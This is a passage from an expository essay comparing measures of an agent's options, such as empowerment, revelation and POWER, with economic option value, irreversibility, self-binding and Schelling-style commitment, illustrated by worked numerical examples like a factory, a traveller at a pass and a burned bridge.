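I is the person's power, h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e, and B is zero once e reaches the error rate of random guessing. The reasoning is that someone who usually attains their goal reveals it by what they get. An observer who guesses that they wanted whatever they got will be wrong at most a fraction e of the time.

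The chain holds in only one direction, so high empowerment doesn't guarantee revelation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a robot that can arrange a person's surroundings in two ways. The person has four possible goals and three steps. In the first arrangement, the robot blocks all four goals but leaves seven switches free, and the person can flip one or none at each step. This gives 9 bits of empowerment, zero revelation and no chance of success. In the second, the robot freezes the switches and leaves every goal attainable, which gives 3.70 bits of empowerment and the full 2 bits of revelation. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first arrangement.

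Revelation does not guarantee success either. Suppose there are two goals, and an interface delivers the intended one 90 per cent of the time. If the interface is rewired so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, an observer who knows about the wiring still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. The floor B falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

The same conflict arises in the lasting version, which has no switches or crossed wires. Suppose there are thirteen possible goals, each to be at a particular place after two steps. A traveller at home can attain all of them, so power and the floor B are both 3.70 bits. From the entry, only nine are attainable, so power is 3.17 bits and the floor is 1.71. Trajectory empowerment ranks the entry above home because it counts alternative routes, which don't help with goals that depend only on where the traveller ends up.

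Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also checked how often the measures disagree in environments that were not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, with eight actions and five outcomes per state, and looked only one step ahead. Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8 per cent of the environments, and revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent. Two random picks from 50 states would match 2 per cent of the time. The state with the highest floor ranked, on average, above 96 per cent of the others on revelation. So one measure is a usable substitute for another when any good state will do, but a poor one when the choice is between two strong candidates, as it is for the traveller. The test also made agreement easier, since every outcome was a possible goal and no wires were crossed.

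The same dependence on goals limits what empowerment can guarantee about future tasks. Ji and colleagues prove that in a world with finitely many states, high potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a new reward, provided the reward is equally likely to point in any direction. When some directions are likelier than others, a highly empowered state may allow no adaptation at all. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that relative reachability could account for such differences by weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it. If nobody would ever want the four home places, their weights would be zero and crossing would incur no penalty in any of the three versions.

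## When waiting is worth more than acting

Losing a place that nobody would ever want should do no harm, but an agent often can't tell today which places it will want later. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly using wilderness and factories as examples. They value an option by the chance that later information will make it the best one, and by how much better it would then be than the alternatives.

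### What a reversible act gains from later news

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a planner can develop or preserve when nobody yet knows what preserving it will be worth. The planner can preserve the land now and still develop it later, but cannot undo development. The OECD credits them and Claude Henry, who published on the same problem that year, with the idea of *quasi-option value*, the gain from putting off an irreversible decision until one knows more.

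Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version, in which all the uncertainty clears up between a first and a second period. Let P be the second-period benefit of land left alone and D the benefit of developed land. If the planner hasn't built in the first period,

quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The first term is the average result for a planner who learns P and D and then picks the larger. The second is the result for a planner who must choose knowing only their averages. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns P and D can always ignore that information.

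Suppose developed land will be worth 6, and preserved land is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Developing is worth more on average, 6 against 5. A planner who learns the value of preserved land before deciding gets 10 half the time and 6 the other half, or 8 on average, so the quasi-option value is 8 − 6 = 2. Now suppose that building immediately also brings in 1 during the first period. A planner who uses only the averages builds now, because building now yields 7 and building later yields 6. A planner who expects to learn the value waits, because waiting then yields 8 on average.

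Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion. Arrow and Fisher added the "quasi" to distinguish it from option value, an existing concept in environmental economics that does depend on risk aversion and can be negative.

### A factory that can wait

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business investment, and their standard example is a factory. The course slides *TIØ 1* give it with these numbers. A firm can build a factory for 1,600, which will then make one widget a year forever at no running cost. Widgets sell for 200 this year. Next year the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal chance, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent. The average future price is 200, so

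Build now: −1,600 + 200 + 200/0.1 = 600

Wait a year, then build only if the price rises: ½ × (−1,600 + 300 + 300/0.1)/1.1 = 773

Building now makes money on average, but the firm should still wait. If it built a year later regardless of the price, the project would be worth 545, which is 55 less than building now. But the firm that waits doesn't build if the price falls, and this avoids a loss worth 227 on average.

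Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, works through the example at half this scale and compares the firm's position to a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building uses up the option, so the full cost of building today is 1,600 plus the option's value of 773. That total of 2,373 is more than the 2,200 the factory will bring in. Hedging the price on a futures market doesn't change the answer, because the gain from waiting comes from avoiding a bad purchase.

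Fisher argues that Dixit and Pindyck's option value and the quasi-option value are formally equivalent. They share the same logic, but their amounts differ in the factory example. The quasi-option value is 227, the gain from news for a firm that has already decided not to build this year. Pindyck's figure is the value of waiting minus the value of building now, 773 − 600 = 173, which also subtracts the 55 that delay costs. The two are equal only when a firm expecting no news would be at least as willing to postpone as to build now.

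### When delay costs too much

The recommendation to wait is easily overturned. Pindyck mentions leases and patents that are about to expire, and a rival that may enter a market with room for only one firm. In such cases the firm can't wait, or can't wait long. The table shows what happens when we change one feature of the factory at a time.

| Change | Build now | Wait a year | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
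| None | 600 | 773 | Wait |
| The chance to build expires today | 600 | 0 | Build |
| A waiting firm has a 30 per cent chance of losing the market to a rival | 600 | 541 | Build |
| The factory costs 1,200 | 1,000 | 955 | Build |
| The price will move to 250 or 150 | 600 | 545 | Build |
| The price will move to 400 or 0 | 600 | 1,273 | Wait |

The break-even points are a 22 per cent chance of losing the market and a building cost of about 1,283. Below that cost, the firm loses more from delaying a year than it gains from being able to decide not to build.

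The rows with different prices show that waiting helps only if the news could change the firm's decision. If the price can fall only to 150, the factory still covers its cost, so the firm would build either way. A wider spread of prices makes waiting more attractive even though the average stays at 200.

The second row has the same structure as the expiring version of the two-region example, where the fuel spoils unless the traveller uses it on the first step. In both cases, the chance to act does not last, so there is no reason to wait.

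### Better information doesn't always favour flexibility

The factory illustrates what economists call the *irreversibility effect*, in which the more an agent will learn later, the less it should commit itself now. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) works out when this effect holds. In Epstein's model, an agent makes a first choice, receives a message about the state of the world, and then makes a second choice. One source of messages is more informative than another if every possible decision-maker would do at least as well with the first as with the second.

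The effect always holds when the first choice is all or nothing and the irreversible act completely fixes the second choice. An agent that has committed itself then can't use any news that arrives, so more informative news can only favour waiting.

When the first choice is an amount, better information raises that amount if the marginal value (the value of choosing slightly more) is a convex, or upward-curving, function of the agent's later beliefs, and lowers it if the function is concave. If the function is neither, the direction depends on the particular messages the agent could receive.

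A planner can pave farmland but can't turn a highway back into a farm, so the prospect of better information can lead the planner to pave less today, as expected. An extra acre left unpaved is valuable later if the planner learns that farms are the better use. If highways turn out to be better, the planner can pave the acre then, so having kept it makes no difference in the second period. Better information therefore reduces paving today only when it separates cases in which the planner would want to stop from cases in which the planner would want to pave more. News about how much more to pave has no effect on today's decision.

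With savings, by contrast, expecting to learn more about investment returns can lead someone to spend either less or more now. Spending wealth is irreversible, which is a reason to wait. But someone who will know more will also invest better, and so can worry less about the future and spend more today. According to Epstein, the result depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value to the person. Better information increases saving if this number is below 1, reduces it if the number is above 1, and has no effect at exactly 1.

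An example closer to an irreversible gain is a firm that orders machines before it learns the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, better information leads the firm to order fewer machines and rely on hiring. If they can't, better information leads it to order more, because hiring workers in response to a high price is useful only if the firm already has machines for them.

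Economists still disagree about how widely the irreversibility effect holds. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good whose consumption may cause damage later. They found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if the consumer's prudence, which measures how strongly uncertainty makes a person save, is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. For the utility functions in Epstein's savings problem, this condition is equivalent to relative risk aversion below 1. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but concedes that it fails when people are unwilling to shift benefits between periods. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the same line of work, adds a condition that is easier to interpret. The effect holds if information is worth more to an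 agent with more flexibility. The firm with too few machines does not meet this condition, because it has kept its money but can do little with new information.

### Two irreversible choices at once

Sometimes every available course is irreversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, considers greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for a long time. The damage may turn out to be severe, which is a reason to emit less until society knows more. But equipment for cutting emissions is a sunk cost that society can't recover if the damage turns out to be mild, which is a reason to delay buying it. The goal of keeping options open therefore supports both cutting emissions now and waiting, and doesn't determine which is better.

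Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, reports Kolstad's earlier results from a three-period model. When cutting emissions involves no sunk cost, faster learning lowers emissions in the first period. When the cost is even partly sunk, faster learning can raise or lower them.

In Pindyck's basic model, society can pay once to end emissions permanently, while the harm done by each unit of pollution varies randomly over time. Uncertainty raises the level of harm at which society should act. With an interest rate of 4 per cent, no trend in the harm and yearly volatility of 20 per cent, that level is twice what it would be without uncertainty. This holds however slowly the pollution clears, because total harm in this version is proportional to the stock of pollution, so past emissions don't make the next tonne any worse. Saphores and Carr, who put the uncertainty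 in the environment, found no simple irreversibility effect when the uncertainty was small, but they recommend cutting emissions immediately when it is large enough. So greater uncertainty can favour waiting in one model and acting in another. *The curious role of "learning" in climate policy* concludes more generally that being able to learn later can make today's best policy either stricter or looser.

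### Menus and future tastes

Economists have also studied the preference for open options without specifying what the agent will learn. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considers a person who chooses a menu now and will pick one item from it later. Suppose someone is packing for a trip and prefers a coat to a swimsuit. If only the best item mattered, packing both would be no better than packing the coat alone, but many people would rather have both.

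Kreps assumes that a menu is always at least as good as any part of it. (Some people prefer a shorter menu, for instance to escape temptation, and the theorem doesn't cover them.) A second condition is that if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a longer menu that contains the first brings none either. Whenever a person's ranking of menus meets these conditions, one can write the worth of a menu M as

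W(M) = Σ max u(x, t)

The sum is over possible future tastes t, and the maximum is over the items x in M. The person ranks menus as if they were unsure what they will want but expected to pick their favourite item when the time comes. Adding a swimsuit to M raises W only if the person would choose it under some future taste.

POWER has the same form. If we write the average as a sum,

POWER(s) = Σ D(R) × max v(f, R)

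Here the menu contains every course f that the agent could follow from state s, and the possible tastes are the reward functions R, with probabilities D(R). The value v is the discounted reward per step, starting from the next step. POWER therefore measures how much a position is worth to an agent that will learn its goal on arriving there and then pursue it perfectly.

Kreps begins with a person's choices and derives the tastes, while Turner and colleagues begin with a distribution of goals that the modeller has to supply. Kreps's theorem doesn't help the modeller choose that distribution. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that representations of this kind can't separate a person's tastes from their beliefs about how likely each taste is. If we make one taste twice as likely and halve everything at stake under it, the ranking of menus stays the same.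 Rankings by POWER don't change either, but rankings by the share of goals for which an action is optimal can, because that share depends on how likely each goal is and not on how much is at stake.

### Before the move, after it, or never

This explains the split over the lasting version of the two-region example. With γ near 1 and independent rewards between 0 and 1, POWER is 0.929 at home and 0.900 in the far region, so a traveller who will learn its goal after the first step should spend that step at home. A traveller who knows its goal before moving has only one term in the sum, so its options are worth exactly as much as the best one, and it loses nothing by giving up the rest. It should leave at once if its best place is across the pass, as it is for nine of the thirteen goals. A traveller who will never learn its goal expects a reward of 0.5 wherever it settles, so it gains nothing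 from having more places to choose from.

Crossing also gives up little flexibility, even though it is irreversible. Learning the goal is worth 0.429 per step to a traveller at home (0.929 − 0.5) and 0.400 to one who has crossed, so crossing reduces the value of learning the goal by only a fifteenth. In the expiring version the comparison reverses, and a traveller who expects to learn its goal tomorrow should cross today.

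Discounting makes waiting less valuable because it delays the reward. A traveller who learns at home that it wants a far place usually still has two steps to go, so crossing scores higher than staying on POWER when γ is lower. The same applies to the factory that costs 1,200.

### What an agent's uncertainty restores

No real agent is certain of its goal or its world, so the traveller with a fully known goal is a fiction. This partly restores the case for keeping options open. An agent that expects to learn something relevant has a reason to keep options it may never use, and a theory of perfectly informed agents leaves that reason out.

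But uncertainty justifies waiting only if the news is likely to arrive soon. Suppose the factory's price will still jump to 300 or 100, but stays at 200 until then, with some fixed chance of jumping each year. Waiting is better only if that chance is above 24 per cent. Below that, the firm should build at once, even though it knows no more than before. An agent that saves its fuel for a task that may never come can make the same mistake as a firm that waits for an unlikely price change.

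The agent must also be able to learn without acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Often its arrival depends on whether someone does. Suppose a traveller with γ near 1 knows what each home place is worth to it but can discover the worth of the far places only by going there. Once it arrives, it can pick the best of nine, which is worth 0.9 on average. So it should cross unless the best home place is worth more than 0.9, which means crossing about 66 per cent of the time. If it had to pick a far place blindly, it could expect only 0.5 and should cross about 6 per cent of the time, so the prospect of learning favours the irreversible move here.

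An agent that doesn't know its world may also be unable to find some of its options. Turner and colleagues describe a state with so many actions that an agent exploring at random would almost never discover the two that lead to particular outcomes. With the same independent rewards, an agent that knows how to reach three of five final outcomes can expect a reward of 0.75 from the best of them, while one that knows how to reach all five can expect 0.83. Learning how to reach more outcomes improves the agent's position without adding any outcomes to the world, so an irreversible step that teaches it enough could be worth taking.

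Uncertainty also does not justify simply counting options. In Kreps's formula, a choice of ten tent colours at home adds no value unless the traveller might come to care about colour, whereas endpoint empowerment rises with every colour the sensors can distinguish.

It also matters who is uncertain. Turner and colleagues introduce their distribution over reward functions partly to describe an observer who is unsure which goal an agent will optimise, and their results apply equally when the observer knows the goal. A designer who can't tell what an agent wants has a reason to delay irreversible decisions about it. The designer's uncertainty doesn't give the agent a reason to wait. If the agent knows its goal and its world, it will cross the pass whenever the best place for it is on the other side and worth the journey.

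## Binding one's own later choices

The case for waiting assumes that an agent will use its later choices well. People who doubt this about themselves often deliberately limit their options, for example by cutting up a credit card or handing a friend the car keys before the first drink. Any gain comes from having fewer actions to choose from later, which the main measures of open options can't count as a gain.

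### Why fewer actions never score higher

Empowerment, optimal value and maximum path entropy are all maxima over what the agent might do. Maximum path entropy is the highest path entropy that any policy could produce.

Suppose an agent permanently loses one action, while the world responds to every other action exactly as before. Let Π be the set of policies, or mixes of action sequences, that it had before the loss, and Π′ the set it has afterwards. Everything in Π′ was already in Π, because an agent that has an action can always leave it unused. It also leads to the same results with the same probabilities. So for any quantity F that depends on what the agent does and what follows,

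max of F over Π′ ≤ max of F over Π

The best option in a smaller collection can't be better than the best in a larger one that contains it. POWER averages such maxima over goals, so shrinking the collection can't raise it, whatever the distribution of goals.

In the lasting version of the two-region example, a traveller at home has 3.70 bits of endpoint empowerment over two steps. Pouring away the fuel lowers this to 2 bits. Disabling every move except the crossing lowers it to 3.17 bits, even though a traveller who follows the two-step score would otherwise never leave home.

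This argument does not apply to irreversible gains. Crossing the pass takes the traveller to a different state, where the available actions lead to different places. Welding a loose steering joint changes how the truck responds to the wheel. Self-binding only leaves the agent in the same situation with fewer available actions.

The verdict is also correct for an agent that always carries out its best plan. Such an agent would never take a harmful action, so it gains nothing by making that action impossible.

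### Plans that people won't keep

Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Revisited*, accepts that people usually prefer more opportunities to fewer, but argues that they sometimes have reason to restrict themselves. They may want protection against passion, a change of preferences or inconsistency over time. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay access to it or avoid finding out that it exists. His model is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later orders, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

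Inconsistency over time can arise even when nothing unexpected happens. In the model of Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the weight of a future reward depends on how far away it is. Strotz showed that a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will always follow it only if this weight falls at a constant rate, so that a reward *t* steps away has weight k^t for some fixed number k. The discounting in a Markov decision process, γ^t, has this form, so the discounted scores use the one pattern of discounting under which nobody needs to bind themselves.

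Suppose the traveller can burn the fuel for heat tomorrow night, worth 10, or save it and cross the pass the day after, worth 15. The traveller gives a reward full weight on the day it arrives, 0.5 one day ahead and 0.45 two days ahead. Today, the heat is worth 5 and the crossing 6.75, so the traveller plans to cross. Tomorrow, the heat will be worth 10 and the crossing 7.5, so the traveller will burn the fuel. A lock that keeps the can shut until the day after tomorrow is therefore worth 1.75 to the traveller today. With a constant discount rate, the preference couldn't reverse, because each passing day would raise both values in the same proportion.

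The lock removes a plan that the traveller could carry out, so the maximum over the available plans can't rise. But it also changes which plan the traveller *will* carry out, and the new one is better by the traveller's present standards.

Strotz describes two ways of dealing with the problem. One is precommitment, as with the lock. Strotz himself precommitted by having his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The other is "consistent planning", in which a person sets aside any plan they know they won't follow and picks the best of the rest. A traveller without a lock would accept that the fuel will be gone by the day after tomorrow, and wouldn't spend today preparing for the crossing.

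He thought precommitment was less common than one might expect because people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will also pay to keep options open. With the lock, the wish to commit competes with the wish to keep options open. If tomorrow night might be dangerously cold, making the heat worth 40 instead of 10, the lock is worth having only if the chance of such a night is below about 12 per cent.

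It is also unclear whose standards should count. The lock helps the traveller who is planning today but will frustrate the same person when cold tomorrow. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and compared the problem to a family of brothers. The eldest controls the income from an estate, but knows that he will die first and that the next brother will divide the income differently. He can set up an irrevocable trust, or give extra to his favourites while he is in charge.

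On this view, binding oneself is close to binding somebody else. Elster moves towards a similar position on constitutions in the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He had once treated them as devices by which a society binds itself, but came to think it closer to the truth that people in politics try to bind others. He recalls that Ulysses, besides having himself tied to the mast, put wax in his rowers' ears.

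### Temptation without a change of mind

A person may want fewer options even if their preferences never change. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider someone who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She wants the vegetarian dish but knows that a hamburger will tempt her at noon. She may give in, or she may resist and find it unpleasant. Either way, she would be better off at a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers.

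A standard decision-maker judges a menu by its best item. If menu A is better than menu B, adding B's items to A makes no difference. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this with a weaker condition, *set betweenness*:

If A is at least as good as B, then A is at least as good as A ∪ B, and A ∪ B is at least as good as B.

Here A ∪ B is the menu containing every item from both. Adding B's items can make A worse, but never worse than having B alone. Together with standard assumptions about choice under risk, this condition holds exactly when one can write the value of a menu as

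U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maxima run over the items in A. The function u gives an item's value when there is no alternative, and v measures how tempting the item is. At lunchtime the person picks the item with the highest u + v. Exercising self-control lowers her utility by the difference in v between the most tempting item and the one she picks.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 3 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 0 and v = 2.

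| Menu | Calculation | Value | She eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | (3 + 0) − 0 | 3 | Vegetarian dish |
| Both | (3 + 0) − 2 | 1 | Vegetarian dish |
| Hamburger only | (0 + 2) − 2 | 0 | Hamburger |

Taking the hamburger off the full menu raises the menu's value from 1 to 3 without changing what she eats, but a count of options would fall from 1 bit to 0. If the hamburger were more tempting, with v = 4, she would give in and eat it, and the full menu would be worth 0, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

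The monotonicity argument doesn't apply here because the value of a meal depends on what else was on the menu, as well as on what she does and what follows. Gul and Pesendorfer contrast their account with Strotz's. If self-control is never worth the effort, their decision-maker behaves just as his does. But removing an option can make their decision-maker clearly better off, because she is one person with constant preferences, whereas in Strotz's account it can never be a clear improvement, because a later self loses something it wants.

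Set betweenness excludes some plausible cases. Gul and Pesendorfer mention that temptations may accumulate, so that two menus combined are worse than either alone. The condition also excludes Kreps's traveller, who prefers packing both a coat and a swimsuit to packing only one of them. A person who faces both temptation and uncertainty has reasons to shorten a menu and reasons to lengthen it, so neither theory is enough to advise them.

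### Paying to stay ignorant

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should plan when it expects to depart from its plan. A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards, predicting what it will do later and taking that as given when deciding what to do now. This is close to Strotz's consistent planning. A *resolute* chooser picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, even when another action would serve the chooser better.

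Gallow illustrates the difference with a case called Pay for Ignorance. An agent wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. At stage 1 it can hand over 90 paperclips or nothing, and at stage 2 it can hand over one or nothing. The day before, a predictor studied the agent's program. If it foresaw that the agent would hand over the single paperclip at stage 2, it awarded the agent 100 paperclips in advance. The agent learns the prediction if it keeps its 90 paperclips at stage 1, but not if it hands them over. The predictor is never wrong, and the agent knows all this.

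| Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Paperclips at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 90 | Pay one | 99 |
| Keep the 90 | Pay nothing | 0 |
| Pay 90 | Pay one | 9 |
| Pay 90 | Pay nothing | −90 |

The best plan is to keep the 90 and then hand over one. But a sophisticated agent can't rely on itself to follow this plan. Once it knows the prediction, it can only lose by handing over a paperclip, so it won't. The predictor will have foreseen this, and the agent will end with nothing.

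Suppose the agent gives up 90 of its 100 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Gallow's agent chooses the action it would be most glad to learn it had taken. Without knowing the prediction, it would be glad to learn that it gives up one more paperclip at stage 2, because that would mean it already has the 100. It therefore gives up that paperclip and ends with 9. Since it would end with 0 if it learned the prediction, the sophisticated agent gives up the 90 to stay ignorant. A resolute agent keeps the 90, gives up only the one at stage 2, and ends with 99.

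In the factory example, a firm could always ignore news, so news could never hurt it. Pay for Ignorance differs because the sophisticated agent knows it won't ignore the news.

Suppose the agent can bind itself at stage 1 to pay one paperclip at stage 2, whatever it has learned by then. A sophisticated agent will do so and end with 99 paperclips, as the resolute agent does. Gallow concludes that the two then behave identically. The power to self-bind is worth 90 paperclips to the sophisticated agent and nothing to the resolute one, which would pay without it.

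This gain doesn't contradict the monotonicity argument either, because the world's response isn't fixed: the prediction depends on the agent's program, and differs if that program leads the agent to bind itself. If the agent had the 100 paperclips regardless of the prediction, binding itself to give one up would only leave it one paperclip worse off.

### Can a decision bind by itself?

If resolute choice is rational, an agent capable of it does not need to restrict its later options. Elster's definition of self-binding, as Verbeek (2007) explains in *Rational Self-Commitment*, requires the agent to do something now, beyond merely deciding, that leaves it with fewer alternatives later. Elster holds that to prefer an option is to choose it when it is available. On this view, nobody can act against their preference at the time, so an agent can prevent a later choice only by changing which options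 will be available.

Verbeek rejects this view of preference. In his version of the story, Ulysses is walking home from the office past a bar called the Sirens. He wants to go home for dinner but expects to want a beer once his friends call out to him. On Verbeek's account, the decision to go home makes it irrational for Ulysses to reconsider unless he learns something new, though he can still go into the bar. Planning ahead is reasonable because people have limited time and make mistakes at the last minute.

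This defence works only if Ulysses has some reason to distrust his later judgement. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repellent but expects to seek their company in a few years. Mark shouldn't resolve now to avoid them for ever, because what is good for him may change. Whether a person should resist a later preference therefore depends on whether it would be a mistake or reflect a genuine change in what is good for them, which can't be read from a list of available actions.

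Gallow illustrates how far apart the two theories are with an agent that pays at neither stage and ends with nothing. The sophisticated theory holds that the agent was wrong not to buy ignorance at stage 1 but acted rationally at stage 2. The resolute theory holds that it was right to keep the 90 paperclips at stage 1 and wrong to keep the last one at stage 2.

### Scoring what the agent would do

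A measure can register the benefit of self-binding if it scores what the agent would do instead of the best it could do. Turner and colleagues give a version of POWER that works this way. They note that some policy has the reader choosing a winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore introduce a function, *pol*, that takes a goal and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would actually follow. For discount rates below 1,

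POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × E[ V_pol(s′, γ) ]

Here s′ is the state after the agent's next move, and V_pol is the total discounted reward that the agent's own policy collects from there. E averages over goals, moves and results. If pol always returns the best policy, the formula gives ordinary POWER. If pol returns random moves whatever the goal, and rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the score is 0.5 however many outcomes there are.

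Turner and colleagues use this version for agents that don't yet know their environment, but it applies equally well to an agent with a weakness. Suppose an agent can settle in any of three outcomes with independent uniform rewards, one of which is a temptation. With some fixed probability, the agent takes the temptation regardless of its goal. Otherwise it takes the best outcome available.

| Agent | All three outcomes | Temptation removed | Another outcome removed |
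|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives in | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Gives in a quarter of the time | 0.688 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| Gives in half the time | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.583 |

Removing the temptation lowers ordinary POWER from 0.750 to 0.667. But an agent that gives in to the temptation half the time averages only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625 with all three outcomes available, so removing the temptation raises its repaired score to 0.667. Removing one of the other outcomes instead lowers the repaired score, so giving up options doesn't raise it in general.

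Binding is worthwhile here if the agent would give in more than a third of the time. This threshold drops quickly as the number of alternatives grows, because each outcome then contributes less to the best choice. With thirteen outcomes, as in the lasting version, binding is worthwhile if the agent would give in more than about 1.3 per cent of the time.

The same change works for path entropy. Suppose one step from a ledge leads to death and the other to a junction with eight paths. Over two steps there are nine possible courses, or 3.17 bits, and a railing that prevents the fatal step leaves eight, or 3 bits. But an agent that moves at random dies on the first step half the time without the railing, so the railing raises its path entropy from 2.5 bits to 3. Heitzig and Potham's capability-based measure already allows for imperfect choice.

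The drawback of the repair is that computing the score now requires a model of the agent's failings. For POWER, the model must include what the agent would do for every goal. A modest error in the model can reverse the conclusion, as would happen if someone believed the agent gave in half the time when it actually gave in a quarter of the time.

Behaviour alone may not reveal the failing either. The agent that gives in half the time ends up with the tempting outcome two thirds of the time, because that outcome is the best of the three for a third of goals and the agent gives in for half of the rest. An agent with no weakness whose goals favoured that outcome two thirds of the time would show the same pattern, but removing the outcome would harm that agent.

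Gul and Pesendorfer tell such agents apart by looking at the menus they choose as well as the items. Someone who prefers a menu without the hamburger shows that it is a temptation. When a person has some self-control, a full ranking of menus determines both u and v, apart from their zero points and a common unit. But this method works only for people who foresee their temptations. Strotz's "spendthrift", who doesn't notice the inconsistency, makes a new plan each day and never asks for a shorter menu.

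## Commitment that changes what others do

Cutting up a credit card helps someone who expects to misuse it. A bargainer with no such weakness can also gain by giving up an option, because the other side plans around what the bargainer might still do. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". The traveller at the pass accepted irreversibility only as a condition of reaching better land, but a bargainer gains from the irreversibility itself, because the other side can hold out for a concession while one is still possible.

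In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this, so announcing a limit of $16,000 doesn't help the buyer. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, so they would rather not buy. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept that price. The buyer gains $4,000 and never pays the forfeit.

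### Seen, believed and hard to undo

The bet works only if the seller knows about it. Otherwise, as Schelling notes, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. Being unable to receive messages can even be an advantage, because a party that doesn't know the other side committed first won't be deterred.

The other side must also believe that the bargainer will act as announced. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military strategy, Schelling retells a story from Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks safely past the London police because he carries nitroglycerin and keeps one hand on the detonator. This protects him only because the police believe he would blow himself up, a belief he attributes to his character. Schelling thought that a responsible government could seldom rely on such a reputation and should instead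 arrange matters so that it couldn't avoid reacting, or would suffer badly if it didn't.

Finally, the commitment must be hard to undo. If the forfeit were only $3,000, the seller could hold out for nearly $17,000, because the buyer would still gain slightly after paying both the price and the forfeit. The seller could also offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling suggests that bets with many people would be harder to cancel, because the seller would have to negotiate with all of them.

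### Scoring a burned bridge

Schelling applies the same reasoning to burning a bridge behind one's own army. He notes that the US Department of Defense had made it something of a principle to have plenty of options, and he offers a contrary principle that some options "are an embarrassment".

A small game shows how this kind of commitment affects the scores. An agent holds nine places, and a bridge leads back to four home places. The agent first decides whether to burn the bridge. A rival sees the agent's choice, then invades or stays away. If the rival invades, the agent can fight, which leaves both sides in a single ruined state, or withdraw to any home place if the bridge still stands. The rival wants the nine places but not a ruin, so it invades only if it expects the agent to withdraw.

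The table shows endpoint empowerment and POWER after the rival has moved. The POWER values assume that γ is near 1 and that each place and the ruin have independent rewards between 0 and 1.

| Rival's conduct | Bridge standing | Bridge burned |
|---|---|---|
| Invades whatever the agent does | 5 end states, 2.32 bits, POWER 0.833 | 1 end state, 0 bits, POWER 0.500 |
| Stays away whatever the agent does | 13 end states, 3.70 bits, POWER 0.929 | 9 end states, 3.17 bits, POWER 0.900 |
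| Invades only if it expects withdrawal | 5 end states, 2.32 bits, POWER 0.833 | 9 end states, 3.17 bits, POWER 0.900 |

Burning the bridge lowers both scores when the rival's conduct is fixed, as the monotonicity argument implies, but raises both when the rival responds. The agent and the land are the same in every row, so this difference comes entirely from the model of the rival.

An agent that is unsure what its rival will do can average POWER over the possibilities. If burning the bridge would certainly keep the rival away, it raises average POWER only if the chance of invasion would otherwise be above 30 per cent. If the rival would certainly invade across a standing bridge but might also invade after the fire, burning raises average POWER only if the chance of invasion after the fire is below one in six. This limit is generous because POWER includes goals that favour the ruin. If the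 ruin had a reward of 0 under every goal, the limit would fall to one in nine.

### When the fight still happens

In this game, fighting means certain ruin. Pecorino (2018), in *Bridge Burning and Escape Routes*, instead models a fight that either side could win, with odds that depend on each side's effort. A side burns its bridge by raising its own loss from defeat. This makes it fight harder and win more often, but Pecorino proves that burning the bridge always lowers that side's expected payoff if both sides still fight, so it can help only by making the opponent give up.

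Pecorino's formulas show how abrupt the change can be. Suppose victory is worth 10 to each side, defeat is initially worth 0, and the odds respond fairly sharply to effort (a scale parameter of 1.5).

| Extra loss the burner accepts in defeat | Burner's chance of winning | Burner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 57% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 65% | −0.42 |
| 6 | Opponent concedes | 10 |

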